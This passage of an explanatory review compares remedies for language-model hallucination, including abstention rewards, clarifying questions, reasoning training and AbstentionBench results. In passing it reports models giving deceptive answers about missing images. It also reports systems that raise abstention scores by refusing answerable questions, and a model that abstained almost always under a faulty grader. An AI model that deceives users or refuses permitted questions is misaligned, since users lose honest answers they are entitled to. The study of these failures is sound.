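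The size of the reward for abstaining also affects how often a model refuses. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers on CRAG from 19% to 16%, but it cut right answers from 57% to 51%. By this count, about 63% of the extra answers the model withheld would have been right. That is consistent with the thresholds calculated above, because the higher reward favors withholding answers that are between 50% and 75% likely to be right.

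An unreliable grader can make the method fail. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple set of rules, the trained model abstained about 96% of the time and got almost nothing right. The rules presumably rejected many correct answers because of their wording, which made abstaining the safest choice.

Even the best method transferred unevenly to other kinds of question. On CRAG, 30% of the answers the trained Llama 3.1 8B gave from memory were wrong. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps, it abstained 76% of the time, yet two-thirds of the answers it did give were wrong. A model that had fully learned the rule would have declined most of those questions too. Damani and colleagues found a similar limit. Their model's confidence was still off by 21 points on average outside its training task. For a version trained on math, they first fine-tuned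 the model on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This gave the best calibration on other subjects, but accuracy there fell from 47.8% before any training to 43.8%.

### Reasoning training and unanswerable problems

Developers often train reasoning models on math problems and reward correct results. These problems normally all have solutions, so a model gets no reward for saying that one can't be solved. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect using math problems with missing or ambiguous information, similar to the snowball problem that omits how many snowballs Jay needs. Standard reinforcement learning could cut the rate at which models declined such problems by more than 80%.

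Shi and colleagues made 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded the model for recognizing them. This largely restored the model's refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. They report that the benefit extended to other math problems and to factual questions.

OpenAI also trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks with missing content, and the model gave far fewer deceptive answers about missing images than o3, as the section on user requests reported. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from that training. The figures come from OpenAI. An outside group could repeat the test on both models, but only OpenAI could train a version of gpt-5-thinking without those tasks for comparison.

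## Comparing the remedies on the same errors

Clarifying questions, conversation design and retraining have each reduced errors in some experiments, but researchers have mostly tested them on different models and questions. A developer choosing only one needs to know how well each one reduces the same errors. In this section, a hallucination is a definite answer that is false or that the available information doesn't support.

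### What a fair comparison requires

Suppose a developer tests one model four times: as it is, with new instructions, with permission to ask questions, and after retraining. The results are comparable only under these conditions:

- Every version starts from the same model. A small model lacks many facts that a large one has, so the two make different mixtures of errors.
- Every version gets the same questions, including those the original model answers correctly. A test on past errors alone hides the right answers that a remedy spoils. It also flatters every remedy, because some errors disappear when the model simply tries again.
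- The definition of an error stays the same, and so does the judge that applies it.
- The score has separate counts for right answers, wrong answers, abstentions and clarifying questions, and it includes the extra turns. An open rubric can then state what each outcome is worth.

When clarifying questions are tested, the conversation also has to continue until the user gets an answer, and whoever plays the user should know what the user meant but not the right answer.

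### The closest published comparisons

No published study appears to compare all three remedies under these conditions. Some compare two methods within one remedy. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), for example, compares fine-tuned small models with seven prompted models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but only on writing clarifications. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach both abstention and clarification after a refusal. It notes that earlier abstention tests lack the labels needed to score such clarifications.

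*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025; not the Liu groups cited earlier) comes closest to comparing the remedies on the same errors. Its test, ConfuseBench, has 650 cases. In 250 the model lacks a document, in 250 the question is ambiguous, and in 150 the problem is too hard for the model even with the right documents. The model has to choose whether to search, ask a user played by GPT-4o, or reason step by step.

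Models often chose the wrong remedy. The best, Qwen2.5-72B, picked the right one 55% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 41% for Llama 3 70B. Asking the user to clarify is the right choice in 38% of the 650 cases, so a program that always asked would nearly match Llama. Llama recognized 97% of the ambiguous questions but only 12% of the cases with a missing document. In one example, the user wants a yoga class in New York, but the search has returned pages about London. A model may then ask whether the user means London, when it should search again.

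ConfuseBench shows that a remedy helps little if the model applies it to the wrong error. It doesn't show which remedy is best, because each model applied only the remedy it had picked. The labels also depend partly on whether clarification works, since a question counts as ambiguous only if the model fails on it and then succeeds after clarification. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, but only to write search queries and questions for GPT-4o to use. This raised the share of correct choices from 54% to 61%.

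*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* offers some independent support for matching remedies to errors. Clarification reduced models' uncertainty most when the question was ambiguous and least when the model lacked the knowledge. For Llama 3 8B, average uncertainty on ambiguous questions fell by 37%, though lower uncertainty doesn't always mean fewer wrong answers.

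### AbstentionBench

Another way to compare remedies is to keep the questions the same and vary the model's size, instructions and training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) did this with 20 models and more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have a proper answer, and the rest fall into six groups. The last column shows how often Llama 3.1 8B avoided a definite answer when it should have.

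| Why a definite answer is wrong | Example | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics | 79% |
| False premise | When George Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer* | 53% |
| The answer may have changed since training | A television series' current audience score | 95% |
| A matter of opinion | The most innovative living inventor | 73% |
| Missing context | Which of two students wants to study science, when the text doesn't say | 69% |
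| Unclear intent | When "we" last missed a basketball tournament | 82% |

These percentages are abstention recall, or how often the model abstained when it should have. Kirichenko and colleagues count four kinds of reply as abstention: "I don't know", a request for clarification, an answer covering several readings of the question, and a correction of a false premise. The score therefore can't show whether asking for clarification worked better than declining to answer.

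The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Its instructions included the label for whether abstention was right, which may have biased its verdicts toward that label. Such a bias would raise every model's score, so it matters less for comparisons between models.

Size made almost no difference. Recall was 66% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. Training for step-by-step reasoning made a large difference, for the worse:

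| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (the same model after reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (the same model after reasoning training) | 81% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |

The paper reports an average drop in abstention of 24%, meaning percentage points. Qwen2.5 gave a definite answer to 29% of the questions that called for abstention, and s1.1 did so for 57%.

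One of these questions, about how fast the top of a ladder slides down a wall, omits the ladder's length and the speed of its foot. The reasoning text from s1.1 mentioned the missing length and tried several values, but the model still chose one of the four options. In general, the reasoning text contained more doubt than the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

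Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers pushes models toward definite ones. They tested this with Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Preference training raised average recall by ten points in both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models. The next and last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, lowered it by two points in the smaller model and one point in the larger. These losses are too small to explain the results for s1.1 and R1 Distill. The o1 model also didn't score much below GPT-4o, but OpenAI doesn't disclose enough about either to isolate the effect of reasoning training.

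Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed level or got worse. o1 showed no clear pattern. On science questions, its recall was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a system prompt, which gives a model instructions that the user doesn't see. It told models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was unclear or assumed something false. Recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, without a significant increase in unwarranted abstentions. The researchers doubt that a prompt can repair a basic inability to reason about uncertainty. But the prompt contained no information about the individual questions, so the improvement suggests that the models could already recognize some of the unanswerable ones.

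### Results for later models

The models in AbstentionBench are from 2025 or earlier. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) repeated the comparison with reasoning models from six families and found the same problem. The gap between how well a model answered and how well it abstained was wider in the reasoning models than in their ordinary versions. Better answers could also widen this gap, so its size doesn't directly measure how much abstention declined.

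Some recent models do well when a gap is obvious. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), researchers withheld half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 still gave a confident answer in 6% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 14% and Grok 4.3 in 16%. These rates don't establish a ranking, because the margins of error overlap with only 50 prompts and the rates change with the judge, which was also GPT-5.5. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), GPT-5-mini abstained on 86% of multiple-choice questions with no valid option, and GPT-4.1-mini on 69%.

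Researchers also test new training methods on AbstentionBench, but they don't always use the same setup. *TIAR* (2026) keeps the original judge and draws tokens at random. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) removes the randomness, allows replies twice as long and uses GPT-4.1-mini to check many of the answers. A higher score in one paper therefore doesn't show that its method is better than the other's. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* page covers 23 models, with average scores from 0.49 to 0.81, but identifies the models only by code. It has no labels for individual answers, so readers can't use it to count clarifying questions separately.

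### Fewer hallucinations without better answers

A system's abstention score can improve because it refuses more questions of every kind, including answerable ones. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on questions about long documents, first alone and then as part of a sequence of cooperating agents. With the agents, correct abstentions on unanswerable questions rose from 53% to 91%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66% to 46%. The overall abstention rate rose from 27% to 64%.

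The scoring program can also produce a false gain. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the scoring program couldn't read the format of one model's function calls and counted them as refusals, so the model appeared to refrain from calling irrelevant software functions 97.5% of the time. The paper excluded the result. In the multiple-choice study, a stricter program for reading answers lowered GPT-4.1-mini's measured accuracy from 95.3% to 70.9%, although the model hadn't changed.

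A change of definition has a similar effect. The table shows three invented ways to report 25% fewer hallucinations on the same 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Reported hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| It corrects ten errors | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| It declines a quarter of the questions at random | 45 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| It gives the same answers, but the evaluator stops counting ten errors that include "I think" | 60 | 40 | 0 | 30 |

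Only the model that corrects errors answers more questions correctly than before. An evaluator may have good reasons to leave hedged errors out of the count, but then has to rescore the original model by the same rule. If ten of the original model's errors were hedged too, its count would also be 30, and the scores would show no improvement.

### Attributing errors to the prompt or to the model

A developer could avoid some of these problems by finding out what causes the errors before choosing a remedy. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, published in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, propose two measures for this:

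prompt sensitivity = average distance of one model's hallucination rates under different prompts from their mean

model variability = average distance of different models' hallucination rates under one prompt from their mean

If a model hallucinates on 10%, 20% and 30% of questions under three prompts, the mean is 20% and its prompt sensitivity is the average distance from that mean, (0.10 + 0 + 0.10)/3, or 0.067. Anh-Hoang and colleagues call a score high if it is above the median of the five models they tested. They attribute errors mainly to the prompt when prompt sensitivity is high and model variability is low, and mainly to the model when the reverse is true. If both scores are high, they classify the errors as mixed in origin, and if both are low, as noise. By this rule, they attribute LLaMA 2's errors to the prompt and DeepSeek 67B's to the model.

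The measures don't support this split. Model variability compares several models under one prompt, so its formula gives one value per prompt, yet the paper reports a value for each model without explaining how. The median is also a poor dividing line, because some models will be above it even if prompts hardly affect any of them. Mistral 7B is below both medians, with values of 0.078 and 0.053 against medians of 0.079 and 0.057. Its errors should therefore count as noise under the paper's rule, but the paper lists them as mixed.

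A deeper problem is that an error counts as noise when all the models lack the same fact. Every model gets a stranger's birthday wrong under every prompt, so both measures are close to zero. Model variability detects only differences between models, so it misses a gap they all share.

The prompts also differ in more than clarity. Hallucination rates were 38.3% with vague prompts and 18.1% with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. But the paper's example of a vague prompt suggests that the Swiss capital is Geneva, and its example of a reasoning prompt states that the capital is Bern. If the other prompts were similar, much of the difference comes from hints toward wrong or right answers. The paper also gives hallucination rates for GPT-4 but says elsewhere that it didn't evaluate GPT-4. Testing several prompts on several models is still a good way to compare remedies, provided that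 the prompts contain no hints.

### One hundred errors in two mixtures

The best remedy depends on how common each kind of error is. Two invented products, each with 100 wrong answers, illustrate this. For a shopping assistant whose users write short messages, 60 errors come from unclear questions, 25 involve facts the model can reach with another prompt, and 15 involve facts it can't reach. For an archive's reference assistant whose users ask precise questions about obscure people, the counts are 10, 30 and 60, in the same order.

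The rates for each remedy come from experiments described earlier:

- **Asking:** 40%, the share of wrong answers to shortened questions for which the same model had answered the full question correctly, in the study by Sadi and colleagues.
- **Changing the prompt or the sampling:** roughly 20% for reachable facts (semantic illusions) and 3% for unreachable ones (confabulations). These are the correction rates that Kim and colleagues found for uncertainty-based methods, lowered to allow for the errors that the methods failed to flag.
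- **Retraining to abstain:** about 60%, the drop in Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers with the three-level reward of Wei and colleagues. Nearly all of these became abstentions.
- **Retraining on the missing facts:** 93%, the lower limit for new facts learned with self-distillation in the study by Kaplan and colleagues.

The calculation assumes that each remedy has no effect on the kinds of error for which no rate is given here.

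| Remedy | Unclear question | Reachable fact | Unreachable fact | Shopping assistant | Archive assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | 40% | 0% | 0% | 24 corrected | 4 corrected |
| Changing the prompt or the sampling | 0% | 20% | 3% | 5 corrected | 8 corrected |
| Retraining to abstain | 0% | 60% | 60% | 24 become abstentions | 54 become abstentions |
| Retraining on the missing facts | 0% | 0% | 93% | 14 corrected | 56 corrected |

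Asking clarifying questions corrects the most errors for the shopping assistant, but for the archive it corrects the fewest except for abstention training, which corrects none in either case. The ranking also depends on how the remedies are scored. If only wrong answers count, abstention training ties for first for the shopping assistant and comes a close second for the archive.

The remedies also have different drawbacks. The shopping assistant needs 60 clarifying questions to gain 24 right answers. If the archive's model can't tell which ten questions are unclear and asks about all 100, it uses 100 extra turns to gain four right answers. Retraining on new facts requires the developer to know in advance which facts are missing, and in the same study by Kaplan and colleagues it lowered accuracy on old facts by about five points. If each product also gives 200 right answers, a drop of that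 size would make about ten of them wrong. That would cancel most of the 14 corrections in the shopping assistant but less than a fifth of the 56 in the archive.

The mixtures are invented, and the rates come from different models, ranging from 1.5 billion to more than 100 billion parameters. Nobody has measured these rates on a single model, and the rows can't be added together because two remedies may fix the same error. Some of the assumptions affect the results a lot. For example, if abstention training also worked on unclear questions, it would remove 60 errors in either product. Using the higher recovery rates that Calderon and colleagues found for reasoning before answering would matter less. A change of prompt would then correct 10 to 19 errors in the shopping assistant and 12 to 32 in the archive. Asking would still correct more in the shopping assistant, and retraining on the missing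 facts would still correct more in the archive.

A developer can replace the invented mixture with a measured one by taking a random sample of wrong answers, adding any missing details to the questions, and then rewording the questions that the model still gets wrong. With 100 errors, a share of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, which is precise enough to tell these two products apart.
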